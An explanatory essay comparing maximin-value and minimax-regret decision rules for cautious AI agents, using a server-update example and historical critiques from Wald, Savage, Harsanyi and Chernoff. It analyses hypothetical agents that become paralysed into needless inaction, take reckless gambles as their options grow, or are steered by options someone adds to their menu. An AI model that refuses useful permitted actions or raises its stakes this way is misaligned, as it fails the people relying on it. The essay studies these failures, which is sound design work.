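# Minimax regret versus maximin value as the basis for cautious AI agents

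## What do worst-case value and worst-case regret tell an agent to do?

Maximin value and minimax regret are two rules for choosing between options when their results depend on unknown facts to which the decision-maker cannot assign trustworthy probabilities. Both come from mid-twentieth-century statistics, and economists and engineers use them. Artificial intelligence researchers use them too, because an AI agent (a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal) often has to act on an imperfect model of its surroundings or an imperfect statement of what people want from it. Errors in either can do damage, so designers want the agent to be cautious about them.

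Maximin value and minimax regret define caution differently and can lead to quite different actions. Under maximin value, the agent makes its worst outcome as good as possible. Under minimax regret, it makes its worst shortfall as small as possible, where the shortfall is the difference between what it achieves and what it could have achieved had it known the facts.

### Definitions and a small example

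A policy π specifies what the agent does in every situation it might meet. The hypothesis set contains the models of the world, or of the goal, that the agent takes seriously, and θ is one of them. The expected value V(π,θ) is how well π does if θ is true, averaged over the chance events that θ leaves open. Calculating it doesn't require judging how likely θ is compared with other hypotheses.

Under maximin value, an agent picks the policy whose lowest expected value over the hypothesis set is highest. The regret of a policy under a hypothesis θ is the best achievable value under θ minus the policy's value under θ. Under minimax regret, an agent picks the policy whose largest regret over the hypothesis set is smallest. Regret here is a quantity, not an emotion, and the agent may never find out how large it was.

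Suppose an agent looks after a small company's servers and may install an update. Under the benign hypothesis, the update works, but under the hazardous hypothesis, it clashes with an undocumented old program and each server that receives it breaks down for a while. The agent can Wait and install nothing, choose Modest and update only the servers that are easy to restore, or choose Bold and update every server tonight.

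| Option | Value if benign | Value if hazardous | Lowest value | Regret if benign | Regret if hazardous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Modest | 6 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Bold | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The lowest values are 0 for Wait, −2 for Modest and −10 for Bold, so an agent that follows maximin value chooses Wait. The best achievable value is 10 if the benign hypothesis is true (by choosing Bold) and 0 if the hazardous one is (by choosing Wait). Subtracting each option's value from these gives largest regrets of 10 for Wait, 4 for Modest and 10 for Bold, so an agent that follows minimax regret chooses Modest. Wait is as bad as Bold by the standard of regret, because a missed gain of 10 counts the same as a loss of 10.

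If the agent may choose between options at random, it can reduce its largest expected regret further. Suppose it chooses Modest with probability p and Bold otherwise. Its expected regret is 4p under the benign hypothesis and 2p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 8p, under the hazardous one. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at p = 5/6. Both are then about 3.33, compared with a largest regret of 4 if the agent always chooses Modest.

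This improvement holds only on average. One time in six the agent installs the update everywhere, and if the hazardous hypothesis is true, it loses the full 10. Randomizing therefore lowers its expected value under that hypothesis from −2 to −3.33. Somebody who wanted a cautious agent might reasonably prefer it not to randomize. An agent following maximin value would not randomize here, because moving any probability away from Wait brings the value under the hazardous hypothesis below 0.

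Two ways a supposedly cautious agent can go wrong are paralysis and recklessness. Paralysis is choosing inaction or the baseline (a known default, such as copying the people who produced the agent's data) when another option would gain much under most hypotheses and lose little under the rest. Recklessness is choosing an option that would lose heavily under a hypothesis taken seriously when an option with only small losses is available. In the example, choosing Bold is reckless. It is less clear whether choosing Wait is paralysis, because there are only two hypotheses and Modest cannot gain under "most" of them.

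If the agent has ten hypotheses, nine with the benign payoffs and one with the hazardous payoffs, the lowest values and the largest regrets stay the same, because neither calculation counts hypotheses. The maximin agent still waits, which is now paralysis under any interpretation. The minimax regret agent still chooses Modest, which looks much better. But it also chooses Modest when nine hypotheses are hazardous and one is benign, accepting a loss under nine hypotheses for the sake of a gain under one. Its regrets also depend on the menu, the set of options open to it, so adding an option can change its choice among the old ones.

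### Wald and Savage

*From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces the older of the two rules to a 1939 paper by the mathematician Abraham Wald, who proposed treating statistical problems as problems about what to do. A statistician who accepts or rejects a hypothesis takes an action, and the resulting loss depends on the true state of the world. Wald suggested that a statistician who has no probabilities for the states could reasonably pick the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest.

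By 1945 Wald had recast this as a game against Nature, in which the statistician chooses a procedure and Nature chooses the state. Although Nature isn't actually trying to harm anyone, Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for the statistician to behave as if it were. Giocoli observes that Wald never defended the rule much more firmly than that. It appealed to him in large part because it helped him prove theorems.

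Minimising the largest loss is the same as maximising the lowest value if "loss" means value with the sign reversed. In a 1951 review of Wald's 1950 book, the statistician Leonard J. Savage instead defined loss as the most the actor could have earned in a given state minus what the chosen act earns there. This difference is called regret. Savage called the version based on reversed value ultra-pessimistic, and wrote that "no serious justification for it has ever been suggested".

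It is not entirely clear how new the idea was. In the problems that Wald regarded as typical, a correct decision has zero loss whichever state is true, so the two meanings of loss coincide. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, for example, discusses tests that score 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, recalls that he took the regret version to be Wald's own until Wald disavowed it in conversation. Savage disliked the name "regret" because he found it too "charged with emotion".

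Savage's main argument against maximising the lowest value uses the example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 whether or not it was sound. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and causes an injury worth −10 if it is not. An owner who maximises the lowest value throws the ladder away, which may be sensible. But if a free test is available and could ever pass a defective ladder, the owner still throws the ladder away whatever the test shows. This is because relying on the test gives an expected value below −1 when the ladder is defective, while always throwing the ladder away guarantees −1. Savage thought it absurd to disregard the test, and thought this was fatal to the rule as a basis for statistics, which is about learning from observation.

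With the same numbers, discarding a sound ladder has a regret of 2 and using a defective one has a regret of 9. If a test errs one time in twenty in either direction, an owner who follows it has an expected regret of 0.45 with a defective ladder and 0.10 with a sound one. Both are well below the regret of 2 from discarding a sound ladder untested, so the minimax-regret choice is to use the test. This is a considerable advantage of minimax regret for an agent that is supposed to learn about its surroundings before acting in them.

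Savage never claimed to have a categorical defence of minimax regret. His best argument applies when the smallest attainable maximum regret is small compared with what other acts put at risk. A person who follows the rule can then tell any adviser who favours another act that this choice will fall at most slightly short of the best one, and the adviser cannot say the same. Where the maximum regret is not small, the argument has little force. Savage imagines an even-money bet, made in the early 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Someone following minimax regret would toss a fair coin to decide whether to take it, which hardly anybody would have wanted to do. By the 1972 edition, Savage had become convinced that a decision-maker should use personal probabilities, and in its preface he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

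### One formula for both rules

The two rules differ in a single term. Let the reference point b(θ) be an amount subtracted from a policy's value under each hypothesis before the agent takes the worst case. The agent then solves

maximise over π: the minimum over θ of [ V(π,θ) − b(θ) ]

With b(θ) = 0, this is maximin value. If b(θ) is the best achievable value under θ, the expression in brackets is the negative of the regret, so maximizing its minimum is the same as minimizing the largest regret. Lim and Park (2026) write both rules this way in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, but from Nature's side of the game. Nature's payoff is c(θ) minus the decision-maker's expected payoff, where c(θ) is zero for maximin value and the best achievable payoff for minimax regret.

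A third choice of b(θ) is the baseline policy's value under θ. This gives baseline-relative pessimism, which maximises the worst-case gain over the baseline, with both policies evaluated under the same hypothesis. It matters mostly for agents that learn from recorded data. In the server example, if the baseline is Wait, b(θ) is 0 under both hypotheses, so the agent waits, as it does under maximin value.

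Maximin value and minimax regret pick the same policy whenever the best achievable value, b(θ), is the same number k under every hypothesis. Subtracting k from each policy's value lowers its worst case by k, which leaves the policies in the same order. Manski (2019) singles out this special case in *Econometrics for Decision Making*. The rules can also agree without this condition, for example when one policy is best under every hypothesis.

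A payment that the agent can't affect can change a maximin agent's choice without changing any of the regrets. In the server example, suppose the company holds an insurance policy that pays 10 if the undocumented program exists, whatever the agent does. The values under the hazardous hypothesis become 10 for Wait, 8 for Modest and 0 for Bold, so the best achievable value is now 10 under both hypotheses. The regrets stay the same because the payment raises the value of the best option and the chosen option equally. But the lowest values are now 0 for Wait, 6 for Modest and 0 for Bold, so the maximin agent switches from Wait to Modest.

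The agent has no influence over the insurance payment, and the update is no safer than it was, so a critic of maximin value will say that the payment should make no difference. A defender can answer that the rule is meant to guarantee a minimum value, and that whether an outcome meets that minimum depends on everything that affects its value, including things the agent can't control. This seems to be the real disagreement between supporters of the two rules. Someone who wants an assurance that outcomes will never be worse than a certain level has a reason to choose b(θ) = 0, while someone who wants an assurance that the agent's ignorance will never make outcomes much worse than they could have been has a reason to set b(θ) to the best achievable value.

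Manski (2026) notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that people sometimes confuse the two criteria, which yield the same choice "only in certain special cases". He illustrates this with a planner who chooses between treatments A and B and knows only a range for the average result of each. In an invented numerical example, A cures between 40 and 60 of every 100 patients, and B cures between 30 and 90. Maximin value selects A because its worst result is 40 cures, compared with 30 for B. Minimax regret selects B because the planner could fall short of the better treatment by at most 30 cures with B, but by 50 with A (if A cures 40 and B would have cured 90).

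If the planner may divide the patients, they still give everyone A under maximin value. Under minimax regret, they give B to 62.5% of patients, which reduces the largest regret from 30 to just under 19. That share is the possible shortfall from A (50) divided by the sum of the two possible shortfalls (80). The calculation is the same as for the mixture of Modest and Bold above. Dividing a population is easier to accept than randomising a single decision, because some patients actually receive each treatment and the whole outcome does not depend on one draw.

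### Where probabilities come in

Under both rules, a hypothesis is either left out of the set or counts as fully as any other, however outlandish it is. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) explores letting each state of the world belong to the set to some degree. The decision-maker multiplies the welfare in each state by that degree before applying a rule. Extended this way, minimax regret and expected welfare satisfy the paper's conditions for a reasonable criterion, but maximin violates two of them.

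Weighting hypotheses may cause trouble for maximin value because value, unlike regret, generally has no natural zero point. If a hypothesis has zero weight, its weighted regret is zero, the smallest regret possible, so it drops out of the worst case. Its weighted value is also zero, but if all the other weighted values are positive, zero is the lowest of them, and the hypothesis determines the worst case for every option despite having no weight.

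The more familiar way to grade hypotheses is to give each one a probability μ(θ), and with a single probability distribution the disagreement between the rules vanishes. The expected regret of a policy is

Σ μ(θ) · [best achievable value under θ] − Σ μ(θ) · V(π,θ)

The first sum does not contain π, so the choice of policy cannot affect it. Minimising expected regret therefore means maximising the second sum, which is expected value. At even odds in the original server example, the expected values of Wait, Modest and Bold are 0, 2 and 0, and their expected regrets are 5, 3 and 5. Each pair adds up to 5, and Modest is best on both measures. Measuring the shortfall from any other reference point would give the same ranking, for the same reason. The two criteria can disagree only when the decision-maker takes a worst case. As Lim and Park point out, this includes the worst case over several probability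 distributions, because the first sum then varies from one distribution to another.

An agent that plans for the worst case still acts as if it had assigned probabilities to the hypotheses. Lim and Park show this with Wald's game. If the game has an equilibrium, Nature's equilibrium strategy is a probability distribution over the hypotheses, called a least favourable prior, and the worst-case policy maximises expected value under that distribution. This holds for both maximin value and minimax regret, but each rule has its own least favourable prior.

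In the server example, let q be the probability of the benign hypothesis. The expected values are 0 for Wait, 8q − 2 for Modest and 20q − 10 for Bold, so Wait is best when q is below 1/4, Modest between 1/4 and 2/3, and Bold above 2/3. For maximin value, the least favourable priors are those with q no higher than 1/4, because no policy then has an expected value above 0. The maximin agent therefore waits, as though the hazardous hypothesis had a probability of at least 3/4.

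For minimax regret with randomising, the least favourable prior is q = 2/3, so the agent acts as though the hazardous hypothesis had a probability of 1/3. Under that prior, the average regret is 3.33 for both Modest and Bold, and 6.67 for Wait. No mixture of the three can average less than 3.33, so adding some Wait cannot improve the mixture of 5/6 and 1/6.

Both figures come from the payoff table, not from evidence about the update, and they would change with the payoffs or the available options. A designer can therefore check either rule as Lim and Park propose, by asking after the data are in whether it is reasonable to decide as if the implied probabilities described the remaining uncertainty. A designer who is fairly sure that the chance of an undocumented program is about one in a hundred would find 1/3 too pessimistic and 3/4 much more so. One who puts the chance at nine in ten would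 think the minimax regret agent installs too readily and should wait.

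## When does guarding against the lowest value lead to inaction, and when to gambling?

Maximin value is attractive because it selects a policy with the highest guaranteed value, provided the hypothesis set contains the truth. It also needs no probabilities and, unlike minimax regret, ranks any two options the same way regardless of what other options are available.

Guarding against the lowest value sometimes means giving up very little on average. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces a 1994 example of Heger's in which one policy averages 311 points and another 310, apart from a small bonus common to both. The first can drop to 44, while the second never scores below 310. Giving up one point on average to raise the worst case by 266 seems like ordinary prudence.

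### A set of probabilities instead of one

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave worst-case choice an axiomatic defence in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published as a journal article in 1989. They start from a thought experiment that Ellsberg proposed in 1961. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each black or red, but the bettor doesn't know how many there are of each. Correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability fits this pattern, because preferring urn A for both colours implies that black and red each have a chance below one half in urn B, and the two chances must add up to one.

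In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, people know too little about urn B to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of them and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility. For example, if the chance of black could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the lowest expected payoff of each bet on urn B is $40, compared with $50 for urn A.

Most of their axioms are standard. Preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and an option that is at least as good in every state must be at least as good overall. The two distinctive axioms concern random mixtures of options:

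- Uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. An equal mixture of the two bets on urn B gives an even chance of $100 whatever the urn holds, so it is a hedge against ignorance.
- Certainty-independence: mixing two options with the same constant option (one that gives the same result in every state) never reverses their ranking.

The classical independence axiom requires the agent's ranking of two options to stay the same when both are mixed with any third option, so hedging cannot change it. The weaker axiom requires this only when the third option's payoff is constant. The insurance policy in the server example pays only if the undocumented program exists, so the weaker axiom allows it to change the agent's choice.

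Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that the person ranks each option f by

the minimum over P in C of the expected value of u(f) under P

The preferences determine C uniquely unless the person is indifferent between all options. "Convex" means C contains every average of its members. Adding such averages to a hypothesis set does not change the lowest value, because an average of two expected values is never below the smaller one.

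The theorem supports the form of the rule but doesn't determine how large C should be. If C contains a single distribution, the rule is just expected utility. In the server example, suppose the chance of the hazardous hypothesis could be anything from zero up to some cap. The agent then chooses Bold if the cap is below 1/3, Modest if it is between 1/3 and 3/4, and Wait if it is higher. All three agents satisfy the axioms, so somebody still has to choose the cap. Nehring (2016) cautions more generally that such a representation describes a class of behaviour without explaining it, and that formal inference alone cannot recover a person's reasoning from their choices. The axioms therefore show that a worst-case agent can be coherent, but not that a designer should want one.

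### How one hypothesis produces paralysis

The maximin agent in the server example would still wait if Modest were worth 6 million under the benign hypothesis instead of 6, because Modest carries a small possible loss and waiting carries none. As long as inaction keeps its value of 0, adding hypotheses can only push the agent further toward waiting, since a new hypothesis can lower an action's worst-case value but never raise it. If the designers include enough hypotheses about what could go wrong, every action will have a worst case below 0 and the agent will do nothing.

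Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, gives the best-known version of the complaint that maximin leads to inaction. Harsanyi, an economist, was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people choosing their society's institutions without knowing their own place in it would use maximin. He imagines someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so a person who follows maximin stays in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however good the job. Such a person could never cross a street or drive over a bridge either. Harsanyi argues that maximin violates continuity because it makes behaviour depend entirely on an unfavourable possibility, no matter how small its probability.

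The example is less decisive against maximin value as defined here, because V(π,θ) already averages over chance events. Suppose the New York job is worth 1, the Chicago job 10 and death −10,000, and the agent's hypotheses put the chance of a crash at one in a million or one in 100,000. The lowest expected value of going to Chicago is then about 9.9, so the agent gets on the plane. But if someone adds the hypothesis that this particular plane has a fault that will certainly make it crash, the lowest value becomes −10,000 and the agent stays at home. Harsanyi's objection therefore applies whenever a remote possibility is included as a separate hypothesis, which may depend on little more than how the designer wrote the model.

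Harsanyi also argues that a maximin decision-maker can't avoid probabilities, since following the rule amounts to giving the worst case a probability of "one (or nearly one)". This is too strong for a single choice. With the values above, refusing the Chicago job would make sense for anyone who put the chance of a crash above about one in 1,100. But a maximin decision-maker would refuse the job however attractive it became, and the probability needed to justify refusing approaches one as the job becomes more attractive.

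Harsanyi reports and disputes several replies available to Rawls. Rawls held that maximin is reasonable only in some situations. Harsanyi answers that in those situations it sacrifices little or no expected utility, which is certainly true of Heger's example. Rawls also objected to probabilities that have no empirical basis. Harsanyi responds that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign anyway. For example, someone who chooses between $100 if a candidate wins and $100 if the candidate loses shows which result they think at least as likely. Ellsberg's urns are a problem for this argument, since the choices there fit no single probability. Harsanyi finds the axioms that require a single probability compelling, but the two he quotes are transitivity and a preference for a more valuable prize at the same odds. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep transitivity, and keep the second axiom where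 the odds are known, but they give up full independence.

Rawls also thought that a maximin choice would be easier to justify to one's descendants. Harsanyi replies that everyone except the worst-off person could complain that an ancestor had given that person's interests undue priority. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, attributes the disagreement to different moral ideals rather than a technical mistake by Rawls. On this view, Rawls leaves out probabilities to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality between people. That may well justify his use of maximin, but it gives little reason for an agent to use maximin when deciding whether to update servers, because the rival hypotheses are not people with claims on each other.

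### Perry and Caul

A later argument against maximising minimum expected utility uses two imaginary agents. Paranoid Perry believes that nature settles every ambiguous question after Perry has chosen, and always to Perry's disadvantage. Cautious Caul believes that each hypothesis describes a part of reality, and cares only about the part with the worst odds. Both maximise expected utility, and both choose as a maximin agent would. The argument is that neither Perry's belief nor Caul's preference is sensible, so the maximin rule isn't either.

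Suppose one of two tennis players beats the other 99 times in 100, but Perry doesn't know which is better. A bookmaker offers Perry odds of 2:1 on either player. Perry declines, certain that whichever player it names will turn out to be the weaker. This refusal seems absurd, and a maximin agent that can toss a coin doesn't have to make it. If the agent chooses a player at random, it wins half the time under both hypotheses, so it expects to gain 50 cents on a $1 stake. Refusal follows from maximin only if the agent cannot randomise, or if an opponent really does respond after the coin has landed. The argument includes the concession that Perry's paranoia is justified against a real opponent of that sort.

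The second example is harder to answer. The agent must open drawer A or drawer B of a box without knowing which of two boxes it faces. Drawer B pays $2 in the worse box and $10 in the better one. Drawer A has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of paying a prize large enough (over $99,200) to raise its expected value in the worse box above $2. Perry opens drawer A because it is cautious only about which box it faces. Within a box it knows the odds, so it accepts even a very risky gamble if the expected value is high enough.

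According to this argument, caution belongs in the utilities. Someone who would find losing $1,000 dreadful should give that loss a very low utility, and they will then choose drawer B by maximizing expected utility. This is right about risks with known odds, although a maximin agent with the same utilities would also choose drawer B. It helps less when nobody can reliably write down the odds or the utilities. Even on this argument, worst-case thinking can be a useful heuristic for people, because they are overconfident and cannot calculate their utilities correctly. A designer with an imperfect model and an imperfectly stated goal seems to be in much the same position.

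### How one hypothesis produces gambling

Perry gambles because its worst-case evaluation leaves out some of its uncertainty. A maximin agent can also gamble because of the worst case itself. In Harsanyi's example, which has the same structure, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Under Rawls's principle, the doctor treats the cancer patient because that patient is worse off either way, even though the drug would do the other more good.

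Suppose the server agent takes seriously a third hypothesis, that an intruder already controls the network and nearly everything will be lost by morning. If that is true, updating every server tonight would save a little.

| Option | Value if benign | Value if hazardous | Value if hopeless | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | −50 | −50 | 10 |
| Modest | 6 | −2 | −50 | −50 | 4 |
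| Bold | 10 | −10 | −49 | −49 | 10 |

The maximin agent now chooses Bold. It accepts an avoidable loss of 10 under the hazardous hypothesis to improve the outcome under the hopeless one from −50 to −49. Someone who thought the hazardous hypothesis 90% likely, the benign one 9% and the hopeless one 1% would expect −0.5 from Wait, −1.76 from Modest and −8.59 from Bold. The minimax regret agent still chooses Modest. The best achievable value under the hopeless hypothesis is −49, so no option has a regret above 1 there and the largest regrets don't change.

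Inaction and gambling have the same cause. If every option does worse under one hypothesis than any option does under the others, maximising the lowest value amounts to maximising value under that hypothesis alone. If Wait had been the option worth −49, the agent would have waited. If all three options were worth −50, they would tie, and the tie-break that Rawls favoured (comparing the second-worst cases, then the third-worst) would also select Wait. A difference of one unit, in a situation where the agent can do almost nothing, therefore determines whether it chooses the most timid option or the most reckless one. A similar problem arises when a worst-case rule selects the levels an agent trains on, because it favours levels where even the best achievable return is low.

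If the company could survive an outcome of −49 but not one of −50, the values would be wrong, because survival and bankruptcy should differ by much more than 1. So a defender of maximin value who insists that −49 is a better guarantee than −50 can't appeal to the risk of bankruptcy.

### Repairs

The obvious repair is to drop hypotheses that are too improbable to worry about. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) takes the worst case over only its most probable models, adding models until they cover a set share of its belief. This brings back the probabilities that maximin value was supposed to do without, and raising the share to make the agent more pessimistic doesn't reliably make it more careful. Suppose the server agent thinks the benign hypothesis is 90% likely, the hazardous one 9% and the hopeless one 1%. If it must cover 85%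 of its belief, it considers only the benign hypothesis and chooses Bold. At 95% it adds the hazardous hypothesis and waits. At 99.5% it adds the hopeless one and chooses Bold again.

A designer can instead choose the hypotheses by hand. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) observes that most robust learning methods consider every model within some distance of a reference model, so the designer can't precisely control which alternatives count as plausible. A finite list gives that control. A designer who noticed the hopeless hypothesis could leave it off, though that could be a mistake because the intruder might be real.

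Gilboa and Schmeidler's set of distributions lets the designer take an intermediate approach, keeping all three hypotheses but capping the probability of the hopeless one at 1% and the hazardous one at 50%. The lowest expected values are then −0.5 for Wait, 1.44 for Modest and −0.59 for Bold, so the agent chooses Modest. This seems to be the best of the repairs, provided that someone can justify the caps.

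Hurwicz's rule leaves the hypothesis set alone and softens the pessimism. It scores each option by

α × (its highest value) + (1 − α) × (its lowest value)

where α, between 0 and 1, expresses optimism. Setting α to 0 gives maximin value. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes how Hurwicz characterised the rules that depend only on best and worst cases in a 1951 discussion paper, which Kenneth Arrow seems to have helped him tidy up for publication. The restriction has some logic if the decision-maker is completely ignorant. Anyone can split one hypothesis into several, so the number of middling ones tells the agent nothing.

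With the two original hypotheses, an agent using Hurwicz's rule waits only if α is below 1/4. It chooses Modest between 1/4 and 2/3, and Bold above that. With the hopeless hypothesis added, the scores are 50α − 50 for Wait, 56α − 50 for Modest and 59α − 49 for Bold. Bold scores highest at every α because it has both the highest best case and the highest worst case. Its loss of 10 under the hazardous hypothesis falls between those two values, so it doesn't affect the score, and neither would a loss of 40.

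This is a known defect of Hurwicz's rule. *Taking risks and picking priors* explains that the rule conflicts with the principle that an agent should strictly prefer an option that is never worse than another and sometimes better. The proposed remedy is to give a positive weight to every rank, from the best case to the worst. With equal weights in the server example, the scores are −16.67 for Wait, −15.33 for Modest and −16.33 for Bold, so the agent chooses Modest. But equal weights treat the three hypotheses as equally likely, so splitting one of them in two could change the agent's choice.

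Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, ran into excessive pessimism early. In a method of Heger's from 1994, the agent keeps an estimate of each action's value and revises it only downwards:

new estimate = the smaller of the old estimate and (reward + γ × the best estimate at the next step)

Here γ discounts later rewards. One unlucky result permanently lowers the estimate. According to García and Fernández, Gaskett tested the method in 2003 in a simulated world with a cliff and an element of chance, and found that its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. The finding is old and comes from a toy problem. It also concerns the worst chance outcome, as in Harsanyi's flight to Chicago, rather than the worst expected value over a set of models.

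Gaskett's own proposal resembles Hurwicz's rule. The agent values the next step at (1 − β) times its best action plus β times its worst. At β = 0.5 the agent was still about as pessimistic as Heger's, although it sometimes reached the goal, which Heger's did not. It was probably this pessimistic because the weight applies at every step. Planning with β = 0.5 is like expecting to take the worst available action half the time, which over ten steps beside a cliff gives about a one in a thousand chance of avoiding the worst action every time.

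## When does guarding against regret lead an agent to take large risks?

Minimax regret is strongest in the cases that maximin value handles worst. When the hopeless hypothesis was added to the server example, the maximin agent switched to Bold to gain one unit, while the minimax regret agent kept choosing Modest. Regret excludes losses that no choice could have avoided, so a hypothesis affects the agent's decision only if the choice changes the outcome under that hypothesis.

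Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, point out that infrastructure planners who use minimax regret don't need to estimate costs that their decision doesn't affect. For example, a planner deciding how much electricity generation Britain needs doesn't know how many homes will switch to hydrogen heating. A hydrogen network would be expensive, and its cost is hard to estimate, but that cost is the same however many power stations the planner builds. Like the insurance payment in the server example, it can change a maximin choice but not a regret.

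They also compare the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing every cost independently between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gives an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gives 0.329. A planner who knew the probabilities and minimised the average cost would get 0.325, so minimax regret loses very little here by doing without them. But these problems are somewhat favourable to minimax regret, because all the costs come from the same narrow range and no option offers an enormous gain at an enormous risk.

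Minimax regret also makes better use of evidence than maximin, as in the case of Savage's ladder. Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, finds the same contrast in trials of a new treatment. A maximin planner ignores the trial results if the new treatment might be worse than the existing one.

The main weakness is that regret counts a missed gain the same as an equal harm, which is why Wait and Bold tied in the original server example. The size of a missed gain also depends on the best available option, even if the agent would never choose it.

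### Adding a gamble to the menu

Suppose the server agent has a fourth option, Gamble, which is to update every server and move all the customers' data to the new system on the same night. Gamble gains 30 if the update works and loses 40 if it clashes with the old program.

| Option | Value if benign | Value if hazardous | Regret if benign | Regret if hazardous | Largest regret | Largest regret without Gamble |
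|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Modest | 6 | −2 | 24 | 2 | 24 | 4 |
| Bold | 10 | −10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Gamble | 30 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | – |

If the agent can't randomise, it now switches from Modest to Bold. It doesn't choose Gamble, and the update is no safer than before. The agent accepts a possible loss of 10 instead of 2 to get four units closer to a gain of 30 that it won't pursue.

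No probabilities would justify choosing Bold. It has a higher expected value than Modest only if the probability of the benign hypothesis is above 2/3, but Gamble is better than Bold whenever that probability is above 0.6. Anderson and Zachary give a three-scenario example with the same feature, which undermines the idea that a minimax rule roughly amounts to weighting every scenario equally.

Randomising removes this oddity but makes the agent more dangerous. If it plays Gamble with probability g and Modest otherwise, its expected regret is 24(1 − g) under the benign hypothesis and 2 + 38g under the hazardous one. The larger of the two is minimised when they are equal, at g of about 0.35, where both are about 15.5. Adding Gamble to the options therefore raises the randomising agent's expected loss under the hazardous hypothesis from 3.33 to about 15.5, with about a 35% chance of losing 40.

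A designer who thinks harms matter more than missed gains can weight losses more heavily when assigning values to outcomes. If every loss counts three times, the largest regrets are 30 for Wait, 24 for Modest, 30 for Bold and 120 for Gamble, so the agent that can't randomise returns to Modest. But if Gamble would gain 60 instead of 30, Modest has a largest regret of 54 and Bold 50, and the agent chooses Bold again. With a heavier weight on harm, it takes a larger missed gain to move the agent to a riskier option, but a large enough one still will.

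### Agents whose abilities grow

An agent gains options as it becomes more capable or receives more permissions. Suppose the server agent keeps gaining options that double the stakes of Bold, so that it can win or lose 20, then 40, then 80. If the largest available stake is S, an option with stake x has a regret of S − x if the update is benign and x if it is hazardous. The larger of these regrets is smallest when x is half of S, so minimax regret selects that option. The agent therefore chooses Bold when stakes go up to 20, accepts a possible loss of 20 when they go up to 40, and accepts a possible loss of 40 when they go up to 80.

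Some agents that maximise expected value would also raise their stakes. An agent that assigned the benign hypothesis a probability of 55% would take the largest bet once the stakes were high enough. But one that assigned it 30% would choose Modest no matter how many of these bets were available. The minimax regret agent raises its stakes regardless of the evidence, as long as both hypotheses stay in the set. Testing such an agent with few permissions may therefore reveal little about how cautious it will be with more.

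*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) describes a delivery robot with a similar problem. The robot falls down some stairs while carrying 1,000 cupcakes and has broken either one, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client won't. Continuing is worth 10,000 or −10,000, and going back is worth 0. Checking the box first lets the robot make the right choice but subtracts 4,999 from the payoff, leaving 5,001 or −4,999. The robot checks because this option has the smallest maximum regret, 4,999. If it had another option that doubled the stakes of continuing, the maximum regret would be 14,999 for checking but only 10,000 for continuing, so it would continue without checking.

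New options can also make an agent more timid. Suppose the agent has the original three options and can also spend the night hunting for the undocumented program, which gains 10 if the program exists and loses 10 if it doesn't. The largest regrets are now 10 for Wait, 12 for Modest, 20 for Bold and 20 for the hunt, so the agent waits if it doesn't randomise.

Anderson and Zachary prove that this is a general problem. If an option is better than all the others under at least one hypothesis, somebody can make it the minimax regret choice by adding one suitably designed option that the agent then doesn't pick. They worry that firms could manipulate a planner by proposing a project they don't expect to win. Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret in its yearly review of which network projects to start. An AI agent that accepts suggestions from other people or programs would be vulnerable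 to the same manipulation.

One modification they consider measures the shortfall from the median option under each hypothesis instead of the best one. A single extreme option then has less influence, and in the server example the agent chooses Modest with or without Gamble. But the median depends on how many versions of each option are on the list. If someone adds four copies of Gamble to the original three options, Gamble becomes the median under both hypotheses and the agent chooses it.

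### Chernoff's objection and the axioms

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because of the menu effect, in what Manski calls a famous early critique. The effect violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding or removing an option the agent wouldn't choose should not change its choice among the others. *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a University of Washington problem set, illustrates a violation with a diner who orders chocolate cake, learns that the restaurant has run out of ice cream, and then switches to lemon cake. Chernoff later recalled that Savage tried to defend minimax regret but soon gave in and suggested looking at Bayesian methods instead.

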